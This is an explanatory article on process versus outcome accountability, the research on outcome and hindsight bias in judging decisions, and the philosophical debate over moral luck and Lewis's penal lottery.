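# Process and Outcome Accountability: Judging People by How They Decide or by What Results

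## What it means to answer for a process or for a result

Under process accountability, a person expects others to judge how she reached a decision, whatever came of it, while under outcome accountability she expects them to judge the result, whatever method she used. A school district uses process accountability if it grades teachers on their lesson plans, and outcome accountability if it grades them on pupils' test scores. Hospitals, audit firms, investment funds, sales departments and intelligence agencies face the same choice. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes the arguments over it as surprisingly spirited and occasionally acrimonious.

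In *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019) reviewed 266 experiments on accountability of every kind, published between 1970 and 2016. They noted that public administration scholars had studied the subject largely separately from psychologists.

### Accountability and its three forms

Being accountable means expecting to have to justify oneself to someone who can reward or punish. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify his conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a boss. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Psychologists put more weight on the expectation of having to justify oneself, because a person who expects questions may decide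 differently before anyone asks one.

Suppose a bank manager reviews a loan officer's work at the end of the year. Under process accountability, he checks her files to see whether she verified each borrower's income, counted existing debts, and wrote down why she lent. Under outcome accountability, he looks only at which borrowers repaid. Under hybrid accountability, she expects him to judge both, with weights he has stated in advance, such as half and half.

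Patil and colleagues think that most working systems combine process and outcome accountability, with the emphasis on each varying by task. They give the example of risk-adjusted return on capital, a set of guidelines in finance under which a firm limits the risks its investment staff may take and rewards them for earning the highest return they can within those limits. They also warn that these hybrids often go wrong. In research on teams with both individual and collective rewards, members coped with the conflicting pressures by concentrating on one goal and neglecting the other.

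Process accountability is easy to confuse with monitoring effort. A bank that logs a loan officer's hours and counts her phone calls is monitoring her effort, but she can work late every night and still use a bad method for assessing borrowers. The literature itself blurs this distinction. Patil and colleagues, for example, define pure process accountability by people's "efforts to achieve outcomes". *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, the opening chapter of a Cambridge University Press study, adds that a manager can monitor work while it goes on, whereas people give account of it afterwards.

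Transparency is weaker than accountability. The bank might publish its lending criteria and every decision the officer makes, but on Bovens's definition she is not accountable unless someone who reads them can question her and impose a consequence.

Fair procedure concerns the manager's conduct, not the officer's, such as whether he heard her side before he cut her bonus. Researchers on organisational justice call the chance to be heard "voice", and Patil and colleagues argue that a manager can offer it under either form of accountability. The bank may judge an officer purely on defaults and still give her a full and respectful hearing about them, or judge her on her files and give her no hearing at all.

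### One loan officer, four cases

Both a decision and its result can be good or bad, which gives four combinations. The officer grants the loan in each case below.

| Decision | Result | What happened | Verdict on process | Verdict on outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | She checks income and debts and lends; the borrower repays | Praise | Praise |
| Good | Bad | She makes the same checks and lends; the borrower's employer closes without warning and he defaults | Praise | Blame |
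| Bad | Good | She lends to an indebted friend without checking anything; the friend inherits money and repays | Blame | Praise |
| Bad | Bad | She lends to the same friend without checking anything; no inheritance arrives and the friend defaults | Blame | Blame |

Process and outcome accountability lead to the same verdict on a loan officer when a careful loan is repaid or a careless one defaults. The verdicts differ when a careful officer is unlucky or a careless one is lucky. Two managers can then agree on every fact and still reach opposite verdicts, because one asks whether the officer lent sensibly and the other asks whether the bank got its money back.

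Combining the two standards does not settle the disagreement. Suppose the manager gives 100 points for a good process and 100 for a good result, and weights them equally. The careful, unlucky officer and the careless, lucky one both score 50. If he raises the weight on process to 70 per cent, the careful officer scores 70 and the careless one 30, but he has then more or less sided with judging people by process.

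The law also sometimes judges decisions by process. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) give the example of business decisions, which are legally bad if they are made without due care. A financial loss alone does not make them bad.

The conflict shrinks as loans accumulate. If the bank prices its loans on the assumption that 5 per cent of borrowers will default, the manager can learn almost nothing about the officer from one default. Over 400 such loans, the manager should expect about 20 defaults, with a standard deviation of a little over 4, so 40 defaults would be very hard to explain by bad luck. That calculation assumes that borrowers default independently. But in a recession many borrowers default together, so even 40 defaults in 400 loans may result from the same bad luck.

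### What makes a decision good before the result is in

All of this assumes that someone can call a decision good without knowing how it turned out. *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a National Academies guide written by consultants for executives of American state transport departments, offers one current answer to what makes a decision good. It firmly favors process. It treats the habit of grading decisions by their results as a cognitive bias, outcome bias, and cites business writers who call outcomes "irrelevant as a measure of decision quality".

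The consultants give the example of poker, where "resulting" is a disparaging word for calling a play bad because it lost. They write that the correct play is the one with the highest probability of winning, even if that is only 51 per cent, and that a player who sticks to such plays will come out ahead over many hands.

A good decision can turn out badly most of the time. Suppose a poker player must pay 20 to stay in for a pot of 100, and has one chance in four of winning it. On average she gains 10 by paying (a quarter of 100, less three quarters of 20), so paying is the right decision even though she loses three times out of four.

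The consultants then give four marks of a good decision:

- Factual competence: the decision-maker has understood the relevant information, and her picture of the situation matches how the world works.
- Value competence: the decision fits her values, or those of the organisation she decides for.
- Practicality: the decision comes at the right time, and the people who must accept it can do so.
- Adaptivity: she allows for uncertainty and can change course when facts, values or practical conditions change.

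The guide's list is sensible, but it supports ignoring only the luck in a single result, not treating results as irrelevant. A bank learns whether its picture of borrowers is accurate largely by watching who repays, and an officer cannot adapt to new information if she refuses to look at how her last hundred loans turned out. The poker argument likewise shows only that a single hand is poor evidence about a player.

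The consultants' second reason for caring about process is that a well-made decision will hold up when the public, legislators, the press or employees scrutinise it later. This helps executives, but a bad decision can also survive scrutiny if it is well documented.

The guide provides modest evidence. Its companion report on how the consultants worked, the National Academies' *Creating a Guide to Advance the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), describes a literature review, advice from experienced executives, and six case studies based on interviews. A printed notice states that the opinions are the researchers' and not necessarily those of the National Academies. The guide is a good record of what experienced managers and their advisers now recommend, but it contains no new test of whether process accountability works better.

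### From fixed steps to "explain your reasoning"

People who agree to judge process can mean very different things by it. In the strictest version, the bank fixes every step, including which form to fill in, which debts to count and which credit score to require, and the manager checks that each step took place. In the loosest, he tells the officer only that she should be ready to explain her reasoning. Many professions work somewhere between the two, with guidelines that leave room for judgement. *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education* (Gill, Lerner and Meosky, 2017), a paper about American schools, treats rule-based and professional accountability as separate forms with separate effects on motivation, alongside outcome-based accountability (the high-stakes testing of the 2002 No Child Left Behind Act) and market-based accountability.

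*Accountable for What?* (Aleksovska, 2021) collects reasonable arguments for both detailed rules and looser standards in the civil service. Detailed rules help officials treat similar cases alike and leave less room for favouritism or prejudice. Looser standards let officials fit the decision to the case and avoid signalling that they aren't trusted. Governments in Sweden and the Netherlands have recently looked for ways to loosen the rules for such reasons.

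Aleksovska then tested the predictions that looser standards make people work harder at a decision and that tighter ones make decisions more impartial. She asked 151 public administration alumni of Utrecht University to recommend one of three projects for reducing plastic waste and to justify the choice in writing. One group relied on professional experience alone, another received general criteria, and the last received detailed criteria. The groups did not differ significantly in the time they took, the length of their justifications or the complexity of their reasoning. One result on impartiality went against the prediction, as the people given no criteria agreed with one another most. The sample was too small to detect small effects, so the results are weak evidence that tightness makes no difference.

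In Aleksovska's follow-up with 84 students, half the conditions had tight rules, with detailed instructions for evaluating the projects, and half had no rules. When she asked the students whether they had specific criteria to follow, the two groups gave nearly the same answer. Detailed instructions may therefore not feel tight to the people who have to follow them.

Patil and colleagues point out that most laboratory studies of process accountability deliberately leave the expected process unspecified. Participants know that they will have to explain themselves, but not which procedures their evaluators favour. Their safest course is to anticipate the objections a reasonable stranger might raise, which tends to produce careful, even-handed thought. An employee with a rulebook can more easily just follow it. An experiment in which process accountability improves judgment may therefore be poor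 evidence about a bank with a forty-page lending manual. Two studies can also reach opposite conclusions about "process accountability" without contradicting each other if one prescribes procedures and the other does not.

The comparison with outcome accountability has another flaw. In many of these experiments, the process group expected an interview about how they had thought, while the outcome group could only earn a bonus for accuracy. Some of the apparent benefit of answering for a process may therefore come from having someone listen. Patil and colleagues offer this only as a plausible explanation.

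### The case for each side, and how each fails

The standard case for process accountability starts from the fact that people control their methods but not their luck. A bank that punishes a loan officer for a factory closure therefore treats her unfairly, and it wastes its money because the punishment cannot prevent the next closure. It also makes her bear a risk that the bank could bear more easily, a problem that economists study through models of a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. Process measures also help people see what to change. A clinician who learns that she skips a useful step knows what to fix, whereas if she learns only that her patients are doing badly, she just knows that something is wrong.

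Defenders of outcome accountability reply that "beyond my control" is often an excuse. The officer cannot keep a factory open, but she might learn to spot which local employers are in trouble, and she is more likely to try if defaults count against her. Process accountability gives her little reason to try. Newcomers learn the standard procedure, take it for granted, and keep following it after conditions change. When a loan fails, they can say they followed the procedure.

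Whether to judge people by process or by results therefore depends largely on how good the bank's procedure is. Pressure for results will mainly reward luck if the procedure already captures most of what anyone can know about borrowers, while enforcing a poor procedure will mainly preserve its mistakes. But a manager often cannot tell how good the procedure is without looking at results.

Each form also invites its own kind of cheating. People who answer for a process can resort to cosmetic compliance, which means showing the signs of a good process without following it. The officer decides on instinct in the first five minutes, then fills in the file to fit that decision and ticks "income verified" without calling anyone. Patil and colleagues describe the same worry about personnel officers who pretend to follow equal-opportunity rules and analysts who pretend to weigh evidence rigorously.

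Gaming means improving a score without improving what the score should track. If the bank counts only defaults, the officer can refuse everyone except the safest applicants. Her record improves, but the bank loses good customers and nobody notices, because a refused loan has no repayment record. She can also lend a struggling borrower new money to pay off the old loan, which postpones the default until after her review. Cosmetic compliance is technically also gaming, with a completed file as the measure. The separate name is useful because a manager who suspects cosmetic compliance has to make a different check, comparing the file with what the officer did.

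Managers often assume that results are harder to fake than procedures, so they prefer outcome accountability for people they distrust. Patil and colleagues report that a 2013 field study by Tetlock and others found this pattern among American managers. Liberals tended to favour strict outcome accountability for corporate personnel managers responsible for equal opportunity, and conservatives favoured it for public school teachers.

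The researchers then told participants that people under an outcome system had cheated. When the cheaters were teachers who had altered test scores, liberals mostly blamed the system and wanted to switch to process accountability, while conservatives saw proof that teachers needed stricter outcome accountability. When the cheaters were corporate managers who had manipulated minority hiring numbers, the two sides swapped arguments.

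## Outcome bias in judging decisions

Suppose the bank manager finds nothing wrong with the careful but unlucky loan officer's file, but still marks her down because the borrower defaulted after his factory closed. If the manager would have praised the same file had the borrower repaid, he has shown outcome bias. He has rated the same decision, made on the same information, as worse because of how it turned out.

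*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) makes the idea precise by separating what only the decision maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. When a manager judges a loan officer's decision, both know what is in the file. The officer may also have known things the manager doesn't, such as how nervous the borrower seemed, and the manager knows whether the borrower repaid, which the officer could not have known when she made the loan. A default can fairly lower the manager's opinion if it gives him a clue to something only the officer knew, but not if the file already contains everything she knew.

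Hindsight bias is the mistake of believing, after an event has happened, that it was easier to predict than it was. A manager might make this mistake about a factory closure. Baron and Hershey credit the demonstration of this bias to a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. He told people how a story ended and asked them to estimate how probable the ending would seem to people who did not know it. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities that people who did not know the ending actually gave.

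Hindsight bias can contribute to outcome bias, since a decision looks worse if its risks look larger. But a manager with no hindsight bias can agree that a loan had a 5 per cent chance of default and still mark down the officer who approved it when it defaults. Baron and Hershey told their subjects the probabilities to isolate this direct effect of the result.

### What a result reveals about a decider

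Suppose that careful loan officers succeed with 70 per cent of their loans and careless ones with 50 per cent, and that a new manager thinks an officer equally likely to be either. Out of 100 officers of each kind, 70 careful ones and 50 careless ones will succeed with their next loan. If the officer succeeds, the chance that she is careful rises from 50 per cent to 70 in 120, or 58 per cent. If she fails, it drops to 30 in 80, or about 38 per cent.

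Over a longer record, each success multiplies the odds that she is careful by 1.4 (0.7 divided by 0.5), and each failure multiplies them by 0.6 (0.3 divided by 0.5). After 14 successes and 6 failures, the odds are about 5.2 to 1, a chance of about 84 per cent. With 12 successes in 20, the chance is 49 per cent, close to the 50 per cent the manager started with, and with 10 he should put it at only 15 per cent. Like the earlier example of 400 loans, this assumes that one borrower's luck does not affect another's.

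If reading the file leaves the manager 99 per cent sure that the officer is careful, one failure should lower his confidence only to about 98.3 per cent. If he knows everything about how she decided, the result should not change his opinion of her at all. A manager who takes results into account is therefore biased only if he gives them more weight than the gaps in his knowledge justify.

Baron and Hershey compare learning from results to drawing cards from a deck of unknown composition, where each card is evidence about the rest. If three local factories close, a bank should probably raise its risk estimate for the next borrower. The closures do not make the bank's earlier loans bad decisions, because nobody had the new estimate when the loan officer made them.

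### The bypass operation

In Baron and Hershey's best-known case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

Baron and Hershey gave 20 undergraduates 15 medical cases, most of them in pairs that differed only in the result. They asked the students to rate "the decision itself, the quality of thinking that went into it", from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Every student rated both cases in each pair, which the researchers placed as far apart as they could.

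Students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. When the patient made the choice himself, the averages were 1.00 and 0.75. Across all seven matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success. The students rated the successful version higher in 44 per cent of pairs, the failed version higher in 9 per cent, and both the same in the rest.

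The researchers asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the results into account. One was unsure and seven said no, but those seven had shown a clear outcome bias. Four of the eight said they had ignored the results, though all four had rated successes higher on average.

One objection is that the students may have suspected the physician of knowing more than the description included, in which case a death would be fair evidence against him. To address this, Baron and Hershey told 29 students that the physician had no further relevant information and did not perform the surgery, and they excluded ratings from students who thought that results should count. A good result still raised ratings by 2.9 points on a 60-point scale, a small effect.

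They also replaced the medical decisions with a bet on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody can have private knowledge of the result. A man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected ratings even when he turned it down. Taking the certain $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

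In the last experiment, the person who lost had made the better decision. Baron asked 111 students in his course on decision making to imagine a fellow student choosing which of two decks to draw a card from on behalf of both of them. Each would win $20 if the card was red. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the fellow student drew first from the unknown deck and then switched, which made sense only if the first card was black.

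When the fellow student won both draws, 13 students became more willing to let her choose for them again and one became less willing. When she lost both, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. The rest did not change. Overall, the students preferred the winner, even though they had a sound reason to prefer the loser.

Bad results often follow from bad decisions, and Baron and Hershey suggest that people apply this rule too broadly. A death may also draw attention to the arguments against operating. Students' ratings of those arguments supported this explanation when a physician chose the surgery, but not when a patient chose it or when the decision was about diagnostic tests. Some students seem to have believed that luck is a personal trait. One wrote that a success shows that the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

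### A larger replication

Twenty students are too few to measure the size of an effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Each participant saw only one version of the case, as someone judging a real decision usually does.

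| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Effect size, 2023 | Effect size, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

The effect size is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns closely because the designs differ. The 1988 estimate for the patient's decision was too imprecise to rule out the possibility of no effect. The new study rules that out for the bypass case, the only case it covers.

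The replication differs from the original on whether participants thought results should count in judging a decision. Only 44 said that results definitely or probably should not count, while most of the others said that they should, with averages above 4 on a five-point scale. The 44 still rated successful decisions higher, with an effect size of 0.64, though the group is so small that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

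This is hard to interpret. The students in 1988 had rated both versions of each case, so by the time they were asked, they may already have noticed that it was odd to rate them differently. The online participants had seen only one result and had just rated the decision. They may also have been thinking about blame, and whether results should affect blame is a separate question, which philosophers call the problem of moral luck. By their own standard, the 44 were biased. The majority were applying a standard they accepted, which is mistaken only if they meant to judge the quality of the decision.

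Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether most people would have chosen the operation. Participants who read that it had succeeded were somewhat more likely to think so, and in an exploratory analysis this difference accounted for about 15 per cent of the outcome bias. Neither study included a group that never learned the result, so neither can show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

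### Doctors judging decisions

Experience might protect people who judge such decisions for a living from outcome bias. Liaw, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *Individual Differences, Expertise and Outcome Bias in Medical Decision Making*, surveyed 181 American doctors and medical students. Six questions described a friend who gives up a guaranteed $10 to bet on a coin toss, with payoffs that made the bet good, neutral or bad. Three more described patients who chose surgery.

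On the bets, 86 of the 181 people rated decisions higher overall when they turned out well, 86 showed no difference and 9 rated them lower. The average bias was 1.2 points on a scale from −12 to 12. People who showed more bias on the bets also tended to show more on the medical cases (correlation 0.38). The medical measure is weaker, however, because its three cases involved different patients and operations, so doctors may have had good reasons to rate them differently.

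Senior doctors showed less bias than students on the bets, averaging 0.6 against 1.8. Liaw and colleagues concluded that bias fell with both age and rank, but their regressions link higher rank to less bias and greater age to more. They also suspected errors in the age data, because an unlikely number of medical students reported being 56 or older. The result for rank is suggestive, but the result for age is too unreliable to use.

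*Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) found much larger shifts among practising specialists. The study asked 112 anaesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. Each case had a second version, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent, or the reverse. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate care" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points.

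Some of that shift might be reasonable, because a written case leaves things out and a permanent injury is weak evidence that the care was worse than described. But the reviewers already had an account of the care itself, and a shift of about 30 points looks far too large for such weak evidence. The result is also worrying for hospitals, where senior doctors make this kind of judgement about their colleagues.

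### Coaches and lucky goals

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't control what a judge knows, so they look for results that luck alone decided. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (2015), the economists Lefgren, Platt and Price studied professional basketball coaches after narrow wins and losses. Price reports in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that, in more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17 per cent more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Yet teams that lost by one point had nearly the same records as teams that won by one point, over both the previous five games and the next five.

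Coaches also reacted to opponents' free throws, which they can hardly influence. When opponents made 80 per cent instead of 70, a coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change his starters. That effect is tiny, but it should be zero. According to BYU News' *Moral victories might spare you losing again*, the economists' model implies that hasty changes lead to about one extra loss per team each season.

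Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, made an even closer comparison using football shots that hit the goal frame. Their summary in The Conversation, *Skill vs luck*, reports that 2,387 went in and 10,679 bounced out. They matched scoring shots with misses from within 45 centimetres of the same spot and found no visible difference in the players' skill or performance. The scorers still received higher ratings from journalists and more playing time in the next match.

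The journalists' ratings are partly defensible, because a match rating may reward what a player contributed as well as how well he played. The coaches' choices are harder to defend, since scorers did not go on to perform better. The University of Technology Sydney (2019) adds that a lucky goal helped up-and-coming players more than established ones. A coach who knows less about a player should learn more from one result, as the loan officer calculation shows, but only if the result contains some information, and these goals contained almost none.

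Football clubs make the same mistake when judging coaches. *Outcome Bias Under Pressure* (Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues, 2024), a working paper on Europe's five leading football leagues, measured luck by injuries to opponents' key players and found that clubs were more likely to dismiss unlucky coaches, especially when results fell short of the club's targets. The paper also describes a 2019 experiment by Brownback and Kuhn in which people punished bad luck even though they could see both luck and effort perfectly.

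Sports studies measure what people do, which may differ from what they believe. A club's board may know that its coach was unlucky and dismiss him anyway to satisfy supporters, and a basketball coach may change his line-up to be seen doing something. Jedelhauser and colleagues accept that outside pressure probably plays a part. The laboratory experiments are better evidence of a mistake in judgement, although the field studies better show that luck affects people's careers.

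### Hindsight in negligence verdicts

Courts are supposed to judge a defendant by whether he acted reasonably on what he could have known. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can do this, using a case based on a real accident on the Buffalo River. One group decided before the winter whether a city should pay for bridge tenders to guard against a flood. A second group was given parallel evidence at a trial held after a flood had caused damage, and decided whether the city should have paid. A third group was given the same trial, but the judge warned them that it is hard to estimate how likely an event was after it has happened.

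Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that 24 per cent of the group that looked ahead wanted the city to hire tenders, while 56.9 per cent of those in the groups that looked back thought it should have done so. Most people looking back therefore faulted the city for a choice that about three quarters of those looking ahead would have made.

The groups that knew about the flood also gave it a higher probability, so hindsight bias explains at least part of the gap. A juror can reasonably raise her own estimate of the risk after a flood, but she is wrong to assume that the city should have had that higher estimate beforehand. The experiment can't show how much outcome bias in the strict sense added to the gap because, unlike Baron and Hershey's, it did not hold the probability fixed.

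### What reduces the bias

Telling people about the bias does not seem to reduce it much. The article on Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment reports the same figure, 56.9 per cent, for jurors with and without the judge's warning. Baron and Hershey's students also showed the bias, even though they believed that results should not count.

Hiding the result is the most reliable remedy, since people can't be swayed by what they don't know. Kamin and Rachlinski in effect tested this with their forward-looking group, and the gap of more than 30 points shows how much difference it can make. Aiyer and colleagues recommend the same approach for scientific journals, some of which now review a study's methods before its results exist. They cite an experiment in which peer reviewers were more likely to recommend a manuscript with positive results than an otherwise identical one without them.

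If a case file is incomplete, hiding the result deprives the reviewer of a fair clue to what is missing. Hiding the result also fails if the reviewer can guess it. Baron and Hershey point out that people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. Similarly, if a hospital sends only its disasters for review, the reviewers will know that each case ended badly, so the hospital would need to include cases that went well.

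A manager who expects to learn the result can write down his rating before he does. This should work for the same reason as hiding the result, provided that he doesn't revise the rating later, but none of these experiments tested it directly. Aiyer and colleagues report that a 2016 study by Sezer, Zhang, Gino and Bazerman reduced outcome bias with a related method, which was to make people think about the decision-maker's intentions before they evaluated her.

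The data in that paper need checking because Francesca Gino has faced allegations, which she denies, of falsifying data in other studies. On Many Co-Authors, a site where her collaborators record who gathered the data for their joint papers, her three co-authors state that she collected none of the data for the paper's five experiments, and that Sezer and Zhang collected and analysed it. Their statement removes the worry about Gino, but it is not an independent replication.

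Comparing cases side by side might also reduce outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's first experiment comes closest to testing this, because every student rated both versions of each case. The students gave identical ratings to 46 per cent of the pairs, and many said that they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, but the ratings still showed the bias. Aiyer and colleagues, whose participants each saw only one version, found a larger effect. This is consistent with comparison helping, but the two studies also differed in their subjects, their setting and the number of cases.

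A bank manager will rarely have two identical files with opposite results, but he can ask himself what rating he would have given the file if the borrower had repaid. None of these studies shows whether people can answer that question honestly.

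## Moral luck and whether results should count in blame

Outcome bias is a mistake in judging how good a decision was. Blame is a further question, because people who agree that two decisions were equally bad may still think the one that killed somebody deserves more blame.

Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), give a typical case. Sally drinks too much at a bar and drives home, and on the way a child stumbles in front of her car and dies. John has drunk just as much and also drives home, but nobody gets in his way. Philosophers have usually assumed that people blame Sally more than John. Anyone who does so probably holds three beliefs that can't all be true:

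1. People are to blame only for what they control, and only as far as they control it.
2. Whether a careless driver kills someone is partly beyond her control.
3. Sally is more to blame than John.

Sally and John controlled the same things, namely how much they drank and whether they drove. The first two beliefs therefore imply that they are equally to blame, which contradicts the third. Hardly anyone denies the second belief, so the debate is about the third belief and the first, which philosophers call the control principle.

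Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made the puzzle of moral luck famous in a pair of papers in 1976. Williams expected the phrase to sound like a contradiction in terms, according to Nelkin's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Luck* (2025). Moral luck occurs when others blame or praise a person more or less because of something beyond her control. Everyone agrees that people do this. The interesting question, as Hartman explains in *In Defense of Moral Luck* (2017), is whether the person ever deserves it.

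Williams's own cases differ from Sally's. He imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander doesn't feel, and people would think less of him if he shrugged off the death. Nobody should blame him, but it still matters that he was the one driving.

Williams also imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in the South Seas. Williams argued that only success could justify the choice, so nobody could tell at the time whether it was justified. But we can be glad the paintings exist and still think he was wrong to leave. Sally's case is a cleaner test, because everyone agrees that she was wrong to drive.

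### Luck in circumstances and character

Nagel described four kinds of luck. Resultant luck affects how things turn out. Circumstantial luck affects the situations a person faces. In Nagel's example, a German who moved to Argentina on business in 1930 and lived harmlessly might have become a concentration camp officer had he stayed in Germany. Constitutive luck affects a person's character, such as whether she was born with a quick temper. Causal luck affects the earlier events that lead her to act as she does, and it raises the old problem of free will.

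Ignoring results and judging Sally and John purely by their intentions would not solve the puzzle, because these other kinds of luck affect which intentions people form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry follows Nagel in concluding that none of the factors behind a person's actions is immune to luck. If people are to blame only for what luck does not affect, they may not be to blame for anything. Nagel thought the control principle was too central to morality to give up, and he offered no solution.

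### Denying that results change blameworthiness

Michael Zimmerman, in *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002), kept the control principle by distinguishing the scope of a person's responsibility, or what she is responsible for, from its degree, or how blameworthy she is. In his example, two men each shoot at an enemy. One kills his target, while the other's bullet hits a passing bird. The first man is responsible for more things, since he is responsible for a death as well as a shot, but the two men are equally blameworthy. Likewise, Sally is to blame for more things than John but is no more blameworthy.

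This works well for results, but it leads to strange conclusions about circumstances. Suppose a third driver would have gone to the bar and driven home drunk, but his car wouldn't start. He owes his innocence to luck too. Zimmerman accepted that such a person can be just as blameworthy as the others, even if there is nothing he is to blame for. Nearly everyone would then be guilty because of countless wrongs they would have committed if they'd had the chance. Working out how guilty they were would require knowing what they would freely have done, and that question may not have an answer.

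David Enoch and Andrei Marmor, in *The Case Against Moral Luck* (2007), also deny that results affect blameworthiness. They try to explain why results seem to matter by separating blame from reactions that are easily confused with it. Sally, unlike John, has to face the child's parents. A court may also have reasons to punish her that have nothing to do with how blameworthy she is, such as deterring other drivers. Enoch and Marmor think no difference in blame remains once people set these differences aside.

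A critic can reply that something does remain. Sally killed a child through her own recklessness, and describing that as merely giving her more to apologise for may seem evasive. Whether many people feel this way is partly an empirical question, which the experiments below address.

### Accepting that results change blameworthiness

Hartman rejects the control principle in its strict form and argues that luck in results, circumstances and character can each affect how blameworthy someone is. He relies partly on an analogy in which two corrupt judges would each take a bribe, but only one receives an offer. Most people would blame the judge who takes the bribe more than the other. If luck in circumstances can make that difference, it is hard to see why luck in results can't.

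*What Makes Circumstantial Luck Different and Why it Matters* gives a good reason to doubt the analogy. In circumstantial luck, people are blamed for something other than the part that depends on luck. The judge did not control whether he received an offer, but people blame him for taking it, which he did control. In Sally's case, the death is both the matter of luck and the supposed reason for blaming her more. One can therefore accept that luck in circumstances affects blame while denying that luck in results does. Those who deny that results matter also no longer have to follow Zimmerman in blaming the man whose car wouldn't start.

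### Results as evidence of hidden carelessness

Another explanation is that people blame Sally more because they suspect she drove worse. Suppose an attentive driver kills someone once in a million trips and an inattentive one once in 100,000. A death then multiplies the odds that the driver was inattentive by ten, whereas a safe arrival leaves them almost unchanged. If people know only that one driver killed a child and another got home, they have good reason to think worse of the first.

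One objection is that the example stipulates that Sally and John are equally careless, so the death can't reveal anything about her. But people may find it hard to believe a stipulation that they could never rely on in real life. If so, the explanation accounts for why Sally seems more to blame without showing that she is. If a court already has a breath test and a recording of the whole drive, the death should barely change its view of her, just as a loan's outcome should add little when the loan officer's file is complete.

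Levy (2019) points out in *Putting the Luck Back Into Moral Luck* that people's intuitions are never entirely consistent, so every account has to reject some of them. Denying that results change blameworthiness seems to give up the least. It preserves the idea that equally careless people are equally to blame, and the other explanations explain most of why Sally looks worse.

### Lewis's penal lottery

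The criminal law punishes equally wicked people differently when their acts have different results. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), Lewis imagined two men, Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy, intending to kill. Dee hits and receives the death penalty. Dum misses and gets a short prison sentence. They were equally wicked and equally dangerous, and the law is meant to deter both of them. It can't deter success separately from the attempt, because someone who attempts murder makes no further choice about whether to succeed.

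Lewis considered and rejected several familiar justifications for punishing failed attempts less than successful ones. One is that a lighter sentence for failure leaves a man whose first attempt failed with something to lose if he tries again. But a court could also deter a second attempt by punishing two attempts more than one. Another is that success suggests a more wholehearted attempt, with more planning and effort. Lewis agreed that wholehearted attempts deserve more punishment, but he thought success was much too unreliable a sign of them. Even if older criminals tended to be more wholehearted, and age was a better sign than success, it would still be unjust to set sentences by age.

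He then proposed a justification of his own, based on what he called a penal lottery, in which the court sentences a criminal to a risk of harm. One historical example is decimation, which punished each soldier in a mutinous regiment with a one-in-ten risk of death. Lewis started from an open lottery for attempted murder and changed it one step at a time:

1. The criminal faces the same risk of death that he imposed. If he gave his victim an 80 per cent chance of dying, he draws from eight short straws and two long ones, and a short straw means death.
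2. An official draws the straws before the trial and keeps the result secret.
3. The official announces the result at once.
4. Winners serve a short prison sentence, so that people still take the trial seriously.
5. Instead of drawing straws, the official re-enacts the crime with a stand-in victim. If the stand-in dies, the criminal loses.
6. The original crime serves as its own re-enactment. If the victim died, the criminal loses.

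Courts already use the last arrangement. Lewis argued that none of the steps makes the system less just, so the existing practice is as just as an open lottery. This practice is also more practical, because the court never has to calculate how large a risk the criminal imposed.

The remaining question is whether an open lottery would be just. Lewis wrote a dialogue in which one speaker argues that Dee and Dum are treated equally because they face equal odds, and a second replies that one of them dies while the other goes free. He thought the first speaker was winning the argument but the second was somehow right. He concluded that the practice is probably unjust, though he couldn't explain why.

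A student in a philosophy of law class asked why, if the punishment is really a lottery, it should not be reversed so that those who miss get the heavy sentence (Pomona College, *Philosophy of Law Fall 2019*, 2019). Lewis answered that in most cases the punishment would no longer match the crime, since a man who imposed an 80 per cent risk of death would face only a 20 per cent risk himself. But he admitted that a reversed lottery would match when the chance was exactly even. Most people would reject it even then, which suggests that they want Dee to suffer more because he killed someone.

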